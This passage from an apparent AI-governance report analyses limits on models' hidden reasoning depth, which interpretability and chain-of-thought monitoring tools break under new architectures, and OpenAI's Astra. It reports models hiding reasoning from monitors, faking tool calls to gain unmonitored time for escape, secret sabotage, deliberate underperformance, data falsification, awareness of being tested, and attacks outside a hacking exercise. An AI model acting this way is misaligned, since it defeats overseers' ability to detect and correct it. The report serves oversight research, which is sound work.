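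All these figures depend on which points the assessor marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. The assessor can test whether people or AI systems can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the contents of a point alone. Or the assessor can look at how the model was trained, because a point trained to imitate human writing, with little pressure to do anything else, is probably readable.

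Redwood's version, which Sheffield and colleagues call NLS depth, turns the second approach into fixed conditions. Redwood Research first published it on its blog in September 2026. A point counts as readable if:

- pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, which can include code, images and audio as well as text
- the model can output only tokens whose meanings came from that pre-training, apart from a few markers with a known purpose
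- the developer has not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not pass corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers. Such small adjustments could make the tokens useful to the next layer while removing any meaning they had for people.

COCONUT, a method from Meta that feeds a model's final internal state back in as its next input, fails the second condition, and 1,000 steps of it multiply the depth by 1,000. A model that reasons in an invented vocabulary of discrete symbols also fails that condition, even though each symbol may carry no more information than a word. But a model can insert and delete words in its earlier reasoning without gaining depth, because it still takes in text and produces text. Training a model to do several written steps in a single pass doesn't increase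 depth either, even though less of its reasoning then appears in the text.

The two groups disagree about token superpositions, in which a model passes on a blend of several possible next words instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable, because it combines ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such blends did not appear in pre-training. Over 1,000 steps, their counts would differ about a thousandfold. Redwood's version also assigns a high depth to DiffusionGemma, although *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning.

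The groups also define gates differently. A gate in Redwood's version can apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often replace several of DeepMind's. By this count, the smallest Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 1,954 instead of 4,490. A limit of 3,000 would allow the model under Redwood's method but not DeepMind's, so a rule would have to specify the method as well as the number. For secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

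### Where a ceiling could lie

The most generous threshold in the literature comes from AI safety researcher Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. It counts an AI as relying on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through words or pieces of words. By Roger's count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes around 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could do the equivalent of about 250 forward passes between tokens and still count as relying on text. Roger wrote the criterion to settle a forecasting question about what future AIs would look like, not to set a safety limit.

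His operations are also much larger than a gate. He counts only heavy ones such as matrix multiplications, about four per layer. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard transformer as:

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With lists of 4,096 numbers and a context of 128,000 tokens, each layer contributes 82. Roger's 100,000 operations would therefore be about two million on Redwood's scale. A rule-maker who copied his number without his unit would set a ceiling some twenty times stricter than his criterion.

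Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks thresholds like Roger's are far too high. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that he has been asking experts in circuit complexity about such arguments, and that so far they agree that a depth limit helps much only if it is very low. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound", apparently meaning hundreds of layers.

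Results about transformers support him. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a transformer whose depth grows only with the logarithm of its context length can keep track of a changing state and work out whether two points in a graph are connected. Under standard conjectures, no transformer of fixed depth can do either for inputs of unlimited length. The base-2 logarithm of a million-token context is about 20, and the largest Gemma 3 has 62 layers. The required depth may be a multiple of the logarithm, so 20 layers may not be enough, but current models may already be deep enough to do a good deal of serial reasoning without writing it out.

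Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result that supports limits on depth. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve certain planning problems in which actions have uncertain outcomes. This makes it plausible that a shallow model would have trouble forming an elaborate plan in a single pass. But such theorems describe how the required depth grows with the size of the problem, so a rule-maker cannot use them to determine whether a depth of 10,000 is safe and 20,000 is not.

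Any particular ceiling therefore has to be justified on practical grounds. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning that scored above 17,000 on their depth scale, and would be surprised if any secret model were more than twice as deep. A ceiling of 34,000 would probably admit every standard transformer now in use, but a latent-reasoning model as small as the smallest Gemma 3 would exceed it on its eighteenth unwritten step. Ordinary growth would take a while to reach the ceiling. Depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, and Sheffield and colleagues expect it to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year. Looping a whole model twice would double its depth immediately.

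Looped models also need a rule about which loop count to use. A developer can train a model with few loops and run more later, as researchers did with Huginn, a small public model that can use 64 loops. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped devise Redwood's measure, has warned about a "dial" that a company could set low when it reports and turn up under competitive pressure. A sensible ceiling would apply to the most loops the model can run productively, after light further training if necessary.

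### What models can do without writing

A ceiling of 34,000 would exclude designs that can reason in private almost without limit, but a model below it may still be able to hide dangerous reasoning. Researchers can measure part of this ability by making models answer immediately. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, maintained by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines this as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. An earlier test by Redwood Research, covering only mathematics, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes without written reasoning, and that this horizon was doubling every nine months.

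*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, used a much wider set of tasks. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under a minute to about an hour. Its median forecast was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A follow-up that September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, ran the tasks on Astra and estimated a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5.

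The Astra estimate is shaky, because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and the set contains too few long tasks. The researchers got a horizon of 2.5 hours when they fitted it to the real results from tasks with short answers. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data supported the assumption. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even at some short tasks, such as sudoku, so success at very long ones would be surprising. Their assumption is reasonable, but it largely determines the answer. They had also given Astra a different prompt from the one they gave earlier models, and it helped Astra answer without reasoning in writing.

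The study's most useful result for setting a ceiling on depth is a fit across 35 open-weight models, in which doubling the horizon took either 1.3 times as many layers or 4.2 times as many parameters. If repeated layers worked as well as new ones, the looped successor in the earlier example, with 160 layers of computation instead of 100, could do tasks about 3.5 times as long without writing out its reasoning. The fit may overstate the effect of depth, because larger models usually have more layers and some of the gains attributed to layers may have come from size. One of the study's authors, who also wrote *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, has little confidence in the exact figure.

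Joey Yudelson's *Tentative claim* shows how much it matters whether depth or parameter count is the better guide. He estimated that recent models' horizons were seven or eight doublings longer with written reasoning than without it. If each doubling takes 1.3 times the layers, eight doublings would take about 8 times the depth, after which a model could do internally the reasoning that today's models write out. He later withdrew this framing. If parameters are the better guide, each doubling takes 4.2 times the size, so eight would take roughly 100,000 times the size. He thinks looping could supply only a small fraction of that.

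The dispute is about how much a repeated layer adds compared with a new one. By one estimate quoted in the discussion of Astra, running a block of layers twice helps about as much as having 1.38 times the parameters. On the study's fit, that would lengthen the horizon by only about 17%. If the second run helped as much as a new set of layers, the horizon would grow about sixfold. Yudelson said he was running the tasks on Huginn to find out. Until somebody has measured this on large looped models, rule-makers should count each repeated layer as a new one, because undercounting would admit a model that can hide much more reasoning than expected.

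A model may also need less hidden reasoning than safety researchers used to assume. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents faked calls to their software tools. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a model only has to find a way to fake its records, because it can then use them to gain unmonitored time to think and doesn't have to devise a whole escape plan in one pass. OpenAI says Astra stays within twice GPT-4's depth. The author guesses that this would not be enough to fake tool calls robustly, but that 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth might be. That guess and the layer fit both support a ceiling at a small multiple of present depth rather than anywhere near Roger's threshold.

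### What depth leaves out

Some harmless operations have a great deal of depth. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescales tables of 16 numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. Each rescaling adds about 100 to the model's depth, for a total of about 12,200, although the operation uses no learned weights and could hardly support a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They would let a company argue for an exception by disclosing how little computation the operation involves, but applying the ceiling would then take somewhat more judgment.

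Even a shallow model can write text that misrepresents its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer can in theory hide messages in its chain of thought that no observer could detect. They describe a partial check, in which researchers replace the model's reasoning with a paraphrase and see whether its performance falls. If it does, the original wording may have carried information that human readers missed. This check requires a trained model, so it cannot replace one made before training.

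Depth barely reflects whether models exchange internal numbers instead of text. For models that do, Sheffield and colleagues suggest also measuring the largest amount of computation that any group of models performs without passing through readable text. This amount would grow with the number of models in the group.

Depth is also a poor measure of width, meaning how much a model computes in parallel. In the formula above, doubling the lists from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers raises the depth of each layer from 82 to 86, or about 5%, while the number of parameters roughly quadruples. On the *Think Fast* fit, that increase in parameters would nearly double the length of the tasks the model can do without writing. Even meaningless extra text can help, because it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. When the researchers added the numbers 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics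 question, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points, although the numbers made little difference on several other tests. A company could therefore stay under a fixed limit on depth for years while its models became steadily better at reasoning that nobody can read.

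## Finding which design changes break which safety tools

A rule-maker has to know a design's depth and which safety tools still work on it. Testers can check the tools by applying each one to models with each design change and recording the results in a table of tools against changes.

Besides probes, interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders and steering. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and ideally each stands for a recognisable concept. Steering means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internals while it runs, to strengthen or weaken some behaviour. If the behaviour changes, the pattern probably helps cause it.

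A design change can break a safety tool by removing something the tool depends on. Chain-of-thought monitors depend on readable text, while autoencoders, probes and steering depend on stable internal features. The results of a behavioural test depend on the model's weights staying fixed.

After a design change, a safety tool may work unchanged, and testers only have to run it again. It may need retraining, in which case someone must fit a new probe or autoencoder and perhaps redesign it. Or it may no longer work at all, because the new model lacks what the tool used to read.

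### Latent thoughts in place of text

Coconut, Meta's method of feeding a model's final internal state back in as its next input, removes the written reasoning altogether. Training starts with a model that reasons in words. In stages, the trainers replace all of its written steps with these fed-back states, called latent thoughts. In use, a marker opens the latent phase, the model produces a fixed number of latent thoughts, and a second marker returns it to text for the answer. A related method, CODI, trains a latent-reasoning model alongside one that reasons in words, and pulls the latent model's activations towards the other's at a key token.

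When a model reasons in latent thoughts, a chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to read between the question and the answer, but another tool might replace it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) applied both methods to two small models, with 124 million and about a billion parameters. They translated each latent thought into the ten vocabulary items it most resembled. One problem involved solving three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The model's latent thoughts translated into 30, then 40, then 70, which are the steps a person would write down.

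When the models answered an arithmetic problem correctly, the researchers found a complete correct solution 65% to 93% of the time, if they allowed numbers from the question. They found solutions taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the correct solutions weren't just chance matches.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the right solution. They guessed which calculation a latent thought contained, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the translated result changed to match. For Coconut on the smaller model, they found a full chain of reasoning in 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and in 67% when it had to pass all three. The success rate was up to 49 percentage points lower for Coconut on the larger model, and up to 62 points lower when the smaller model's answer was wrong. These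 drops matter because overseers care most about large models and faulty reasoning. They also warn that both methods train models on human-readable solutions. A model that picked up latent reasoning during pre-training might have no thoughts that translate into words.

Other researchers disagree about what latent thoughts contain. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes them as faithful, compressed versions of written steps, which a simple linear method can recover. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's latent thoughts are mostly placeholders, because disturbing them had little effect on the model's reasoning. The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the models almost always gave the same answers to logic puzzles with or without the latent phase, but needed at least some of it for arithmetic.

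For now, a developer would lose little by not using these particular methods. On the arithmetic problems, the billion-parameter model scored 59% with written reasoning, 56% with CODI and 36% with Coconut, although the two latent methods used fewer tokens.

### Text diffusion and the DiffusionGemma study

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from an ordinary Gemma 4 model, starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times. During a revision, every position can use information from every other position. The sampling procedure keeps the tokens that the model predicts with high confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. For each position, the model also passes the next revision a list of numbers, which is the average of the internal codes for all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. For a longer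 answer, the model adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts another.

If nobody can read those lists, the model can do up to 48 passes of hidden computation in a row. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts its opaque serial depth in that case at no more than 608,016, which is 28.6 times the Gemma model's. If the lists are readable, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma model's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, so 608,016 is about three times too high for ordinary use.

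To decide between the two figures, the researchers removed information from the lists and checked whether the model performed worse. They kept only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. Its scores on programming, mathematics and science tests did not fall, so it had not been relying on the discarded tokens. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real users. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. Most were therefore guesses at the upcoming text, which a person can read.

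Before training, an assessor could not have told from the architecture alone whether the figure would be 1.1 or 28.6, because the readability of the lists depends on what the trained model does with them. For designs like this, a ceiling on depth loses one of its main advantages.

On OpenAI's published monitorability tests, monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. This is slightly better than it looks, because DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which are generally harder to monitor. But its answers ran over many canvases, which it produces in order, as an ordinary model produces tokens. Nobody has yet tested how well a monitor does when all the reasoning takes place within one canvas.

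The model can reason within a canvas in ways that the finished text doesn't show. The researchers asked it to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. It first favoured 9, worked out the reasoning further down the canvas, and then changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and then overwrote it. The 3 was a necessary step in the reasoning but never appeared in the final text. A monitor would have to read the drafts to see it, which the researchers note would make monitoring more expensive.

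Tools for reading a model's internals needed more work. The DiffusionGemma team had trouble applying the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate internal numbers into tokens, to the layers within a revision. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got sparse autoencoders to work on two other diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, but describe the transfer as "not plug-and-play". They had to decide whether to train the autoencoders on positions the model had filled in or on those still blank, and they had to apply steering at every revision instead of once. After these changes, steering often worked better than on comparable ordinary models.

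The DeepMind researchers warn against generalising from their result. DiffusionGemma's lists of numbers are readable partly because its design pulls them towards the codes of real tokens. A model with a different design, or one that had undergone a lot of reinforcement learning on final answers, might have internal states that are much harder to read. Larger canvases would also allow more reasoning within each canvas. The researchers hope that developers will repeat their audit on every new latent-reasoning model. The study is a good argument for admitting DiffusionGemma itself, but a rule-maker who used it to approve text diffusion as a class would be ignoring the researchers' warning.

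### Models with a recurrent memory

A transformer's attention uses a stored record of every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. State-space models such as Mamba, and recurrent models such as RWKV, keep a summary of fixed size and update it with each new token. Hybrids combine both kinds of layer. Jamba, for example, has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that Jamba's successor, Jamba-1.5, needs 9 gigabytes to store a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 80 gigabytes for a comparable transformer.

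Models with recurrent memory can still reason in words, so a chain-of-thought monitor still has reasoning to check. Tools that look inside the model also need to examine the recurrent memory, which can hold information that a transformer would keep in its record of earlier tokens.

The first broad test, reported in 2024 in Paulo, Marshall and Belrose's *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, was encouraging. They trained versions of Mamba and of a similar-sized transformer to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. They then fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether the probes could find the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard probe averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. On Mamba,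 this probe scored 0.97 at judging the sentiment of a text but did no better than chance on two kinds of arithmetic. Steering also worked, though its effects on the recurrent models were somewhat smaller for several behaviours.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the tools largely work "out-of-the-box". The methods did carry over, but the researchers still had to fit every probe to Mamba's own internal numbers. They mostly studied the stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer, which transformers also have, and they did not try tools that trace a calculation through a model's parts. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that many interpretability techniques do not directly apply to state-space and recurrent models. The two assessments are compatible, because tools that read what a model represents transfer more easily than those that trace how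 it computes.

More recent work on hybrids fits this pattern. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested twelve ordinary and hybrid models on puzzles such as "The ball belongs to Alice. Alice is in the garden. Where is the ball?" A simple probe could read the intermediate answer, Alice, from the internal numbers of all twelve. In the hybrids the researchers examined closely, recurrent layers carried the name forward until an attention layer used it to look up the garden. But in some hybrids, layers after the last attention layer could also look up facts in their own recurrent memory. When the researchers wrote a different fact into that memory, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training determined which hybrids did this, so a tester would have to check each model and could miss part of the process by inspecting only the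 attention layers.

The recurrent memory also matters for the model's character. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two hybrids either only the attention record of a text or only the recurrent memory of it. The models needed the attention record to recall exact items, but relied mainly on the recurrent memory to keep to the right language and persona. A tool that checked only the attention record for a deceptive persona might therefore miss it.

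An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot replace what a model writes to this memory, because each update is a grid of numbers and the autoencoder produces a list. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) built one that produces grids. He tested it on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters by replacing the model's own update with the autoencoder's version. In 92.4% of cases, this disturbed the output less than deleting the update did. When he used the same method on the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family, the replacements did no better than chance. Young attributes the failure to a known gap in the training objective, so it may be fixable. Still, a tool can work on a small model and fail on a larger one of almost the same design.

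### Mixture of experts

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) points out that the sub-networks, or experts, in a mixture-of-experts model all write their results into the same set of output numbers. A probe or autoencoder can therefore read those numbers without tracking which expert produced them. Researchers understand less about what happens inside the experts, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that the field still lacks an account of how these models represent features.

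*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) is the largest test, and it is the work of a single independent researcher. Yap used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, 256 experts per layer, and a mix of recurrent and attention layers. He trained nine autoencoders on it, fitted probes for five traits, and used the probes to steer the model on 50 agent tasks. Steering towards autonomy cut the model's requests for help from about one per task to about one every eight tasks, and raised its other tool calls from 0.3 to 2.1 per task.

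Two of the five traits did not respond to steering as intended. The probe for willingness to take risks was as accurate as the probe for eagerness to use tools, but steering with it only suppressed the model's activity. An accurate probe can therefore track something that does not control the behaviour. Steering for autonomy had no effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, because the model's behaviour seemed to be set while it was reading the prompt. A safeguard that tried to suppress dangerous behaviour only during writing would have done nothing. Yap did not run the same experiment on an ordinary transformer, so it is unclear whether the experts, the recurrent layers or the method itself caused these failures.

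### Memory and learning after the tests

Every model in these experiments had fixed weights while the researchers tested it. If a model keeps learning during use, its developer may validate a probe and, days later, be applying it to a model with different weights. Behavioural tests also depend on the weights staying fixed, and more heavily than probes do, because they don't show the model's internals, which might reveal the change.

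Not all learning would ruin the tools. Wang and colleagues found that autoencoders they trained on a diffusion model remained accurate after further training taught the model to follow instructions. But that was one round of training with a known purpose, and a model that learned from months of varied work could change in ways nobody planned.

A memory outside the weights is easier to oversee if it consists of text, because a monitor can read text along with the chain of thought but could not read a numerical memory like the one in *AI 2027*. Researchers could fit probes to a numerical memory, but its contents would keep changing.

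### Training pressure within an approved architecture

A developer can also damage a chain-of-thought monitor without changing the architecture. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 tasks and writes about it in 9 of those cases, which a monitor catches. The developer then penalizes any reasoning that mentions cheating during training. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating less, writing about it less, or both. If it now cheats on 6 tasks and writes about it in 1, undetected cheating has risen from 1 task to 5, even though the drop in the monitor's alarms from 9 to 1 looks like a success.

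Training against a model's chain of thought can produce text that still looks like reasoning but no longer reflects what the model is doing. A monitor that reads the text will still run, but it can no longer be relied on. Developers can do this by mistake. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites a 2026 report by Mallen and Greenblatt of Redwood Research that Anthropic had repeatedly trained against the chain of thought by accident. Graders that see only final answers can have a weaker form of this effect, because a model that learns to write presentable answers may carry the habit into its reasoning.

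Probes may help here because a penalty on text does not act directly on the model's internal activations. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, probes often found the right answer in models that had learned to give the wrong one. But they were far from reliable, and further training could shift the features they read.

A list of approved architectures would delay DiffusionGemma, even though it did as well as an ordinary model on the monitorability tests. It would also admit a standard transformer that had learned to hide its intentions because of how it was graded in training.

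### The matrix

In the matrix, "retrain" means the tool works once someone fits a new version of it. "Inferred" marks an entry based on how the tool works rather than on an experiment.

| Change | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Sparse autoencoders | Linear probes | Steering | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous latent thoughts | Basis lost | Retrain (inferred) | Retrain; shown on small models | Disputed | Unchanged (inferred) |
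| Text diffusion | Unchanged over several canvases; untested within one | Retrain and redesign | Retrain (inferred) | Retrain and redesign | Unchanged |
| State-space and hybrid models | Unchanged (inferred) | Retrain; redesign for the recurrent memory | Retrain | Retrain; weaker for some behaviours | Unchanged, with new attacks added (inferred) |
| Mixture of experts | Unchanged (inferred) | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain; failed for two of five traits | Unchanged |
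| Memory and learning during use | Unchanged for text memory, basis lost for numerical memory (inferred) | Retrain repeatedly (inferred) | Retrain repeatedly (inferred) | Retrain repeatedly (inferred) | Results expire (inferred) |
| Training pressure on written reasoning | Basis weakened or lost | Recheck, retrain if needed (inferred) | Recheck, retrain if needed (inferred) | Recheck, retrain if needed (inferred) | Unchanged (inferred) |

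Most of the architectural changes require retraining, and only latent thoughts clearly remove what a tool relies on. But most of the successes come from models far smaller than frontier models, and Young's failure at 4 billion parameters is a reason not to assume those results will hold at full scale.

### Which changes should trigger which re-tests

Refitting a tool need not be slow or expensive, since Yap managed it alone on a 35-billion-parameter model. A rule could therefore ask for some re-testing after every change and save the demanding tests for changes that threaten a tool's basis. At a minimum:

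- After a change to the experts, the developer should refit the probes and autoencoders, measure their error rates on fresh examples, and rerun the behavioural tests. If it relies on steering as a safeguard, it should check that steering still changes the behaviour in question.
- Adding recurrent layers calls for the same tests, plus a search of the recurrent memory for information that the usual tools miss. The behavioural tests should include attacks on that memory, because *CLASP* (2026) reports that models with state-space layers have vulnerabilities that pure transformers lack. Testers should repeat the work at each new scale.
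- For text diffusion, the developer should show that the model performs as well when it can pass only readable tokens between revisions. It should also test monitorability within a single canvas, and repeat both tests after any substantial reinforcement learning.
- A model with latent thoughts should stay out of use until a translation method can recover its reasoning at full scale, including when its answers are wrong and when researchers have deliberately trained it to misbehave.
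- If a model learns during use, its test results need an expiry date, which could depend on time or on how far the weights have moved. Any memory that lasts between tasks should be in text, or have its own validated probes.
- A new grader or a new stage of reinforcement learning should trigger monitorability tests before and after, even if the architecture stays the same. The developer should record whether any grader saw the chain of thought, and count misbehaviour by some means other than the monitor, so that a fall in alarms cannot pass for a fall in cheating.

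## A worked case: OpenAI's Astra and its looped layers

An assessor must know what changed in a design to decide which tests to repeat. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, outsiders knew from the company's tests that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and from press reports that its architecture was unusual. They did not know how many layers it had, how many times it ran them, or whether looping the layers had made it harder to monitor.

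### What the press reported and what OpenAI confirmed

On 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique, recurrent depth (another name for looping), that had improved Astra's performance but meant the model would reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, adds that OpenAI used it in only part of the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI had promised that same day to deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

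Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on 2 September, according to the technology news site TNW (2026). He wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Several OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

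OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's depth is limited and, in its release documents, that monitorability fell. The claim that Astra loops its layers comes from The Information, though OpenAI's statement about how far it had limited the technique suggests that Astra uses it. TNW also mentions reports that OpenAI deliberately limited what outsiders could see of the model's outputs to improve its capabilities, but OpenAI has not confirmed them. Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

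His comparison is hard to check because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture when it released the model. If GPT-4 has 100 layers, Astra could perform up to 200 layers of computation per token, for example by running 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra uses three or four loops, assuming that a looped model would have fewer layers than GPT-4 but probably at least half as many.

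### How looping works and what it buys

In a looped transformer, the output of a block's last layer goes back to the block's first layer, and the same weights process it again while the model is still working on a single token. Nothing passes from one token to the next except the stored numbers that attention reads in any transformer. Hidden reasoning therefore cannot build up over a long answer as it could in a model that carried its internal state forward from token to token. More loops on the same token presumably stop helping at some point.

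Looping mainly saves memory, because the model reuses its weights. If running a block twice is worth 1.38 times the parameters, as estimated, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion and need 27.5% less memory for its weights. But looping the whole model would take 2 × 7.25 = 14.5 units of arithmetic per token, compared with 10 for the ordinary model.

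Looping can still make a model faster, because chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. A commenter on the same post who had read the paper on Loopie, a public looped model, said it runs about 30% faster than an ordinary model with the same computation per token. Loopie's developers used the saving to build a larger model. Shorter chains of thought may save more money than the looping does directly. In one set of coding tests, Astra wrote fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matched setting that allowed reasoning.

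Public looped models have used very different numbers of loops. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64. Ouro used four. Loopie, the largest, uses two and has 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. These counts come from an AI-written literature summary requested by the post's author, who had not read most of the papers, so they may contain errors.

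### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with three kinds of monitor: one that reads only the chain of thought, one that reads only actions and outputs, and one that reads everything. OpenAI uses the last kind in practice.

In the ordinary tests, nobody encouraged the model to hide anything. The model did a task, and the monitor answered a question about what it had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed the model's answer. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72.

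Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when the chains of thought were longer, but it remained in some tasks. On certain health questions, for example, an opinion planted in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave a justification that seemed independent of it.

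Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra, sometimes because it was worse at hiding what it did. In one task, both models smuggled out confidential figures, but Astra concealed them less skillfully. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra, so its more revealing actions did not make up for what was missing from its reasoning.

In the adversarial tests, OpenAI told the models to control or conceal their reasoning. The table gives the main comparisons from these tests and from others by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

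| Measure | Astra | Sol | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought that followed an instruction about their form or content | 60.9% | 16.1% | OpenAI's test, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| The same | 93% | 48% | AISI's separate test |
| 50% time horizon without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes | AISI's test, competition mathematics |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour | 34 | 73 | OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks |
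| Cases where the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested | 9.6% | 2.8% | The same simulation |

Some of Astra's chains of thought show how strong this control has become. OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then gave the right answer.

When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to commit sabotage secretly, Astra was much better at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. Specialised monitors that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of the sabotage, but OpenAI's production system did not always rate it urgent enough to page the security team. Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks like an honest mistake. In a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, a specialised monitor of the chain of thought detected fewer than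 11% of the answers that Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

Astra could not hide long reasoning from a monitor with access to everything. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve mathematics problems while writing software. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and the monitor detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely limited to harmful acts that need no written reasoning. If so, the most important figure in the table is the time horizon without written reasoning, which rose more than eightfold. AISI warns that its estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

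### Better behaviour, on weaker evidence

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, and the company said this made it confident enough to release a model that was harder to monitor. OpenAI compared the models in a simulation, where each produced the next response in past coding tasks from OpenAI employees while another model imitated the software tools. Compared with Sol, Astra took 53% fewer actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission.

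OpenAI used its own monitor to count cases of serious misbehaviour. If Astra was harder for the monitor to interpret than Sol, some of the improvement might be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This would explain the whole improvement only if the monitor's detection rate for serious misbehaviour was less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely, since most of the examples OpenAI describes are visible in a model's actions, and monitors given only actions did better on Astra.

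Astra's awareness of being tested is a more serious problem. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts and Sol in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that Astra was aligned. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

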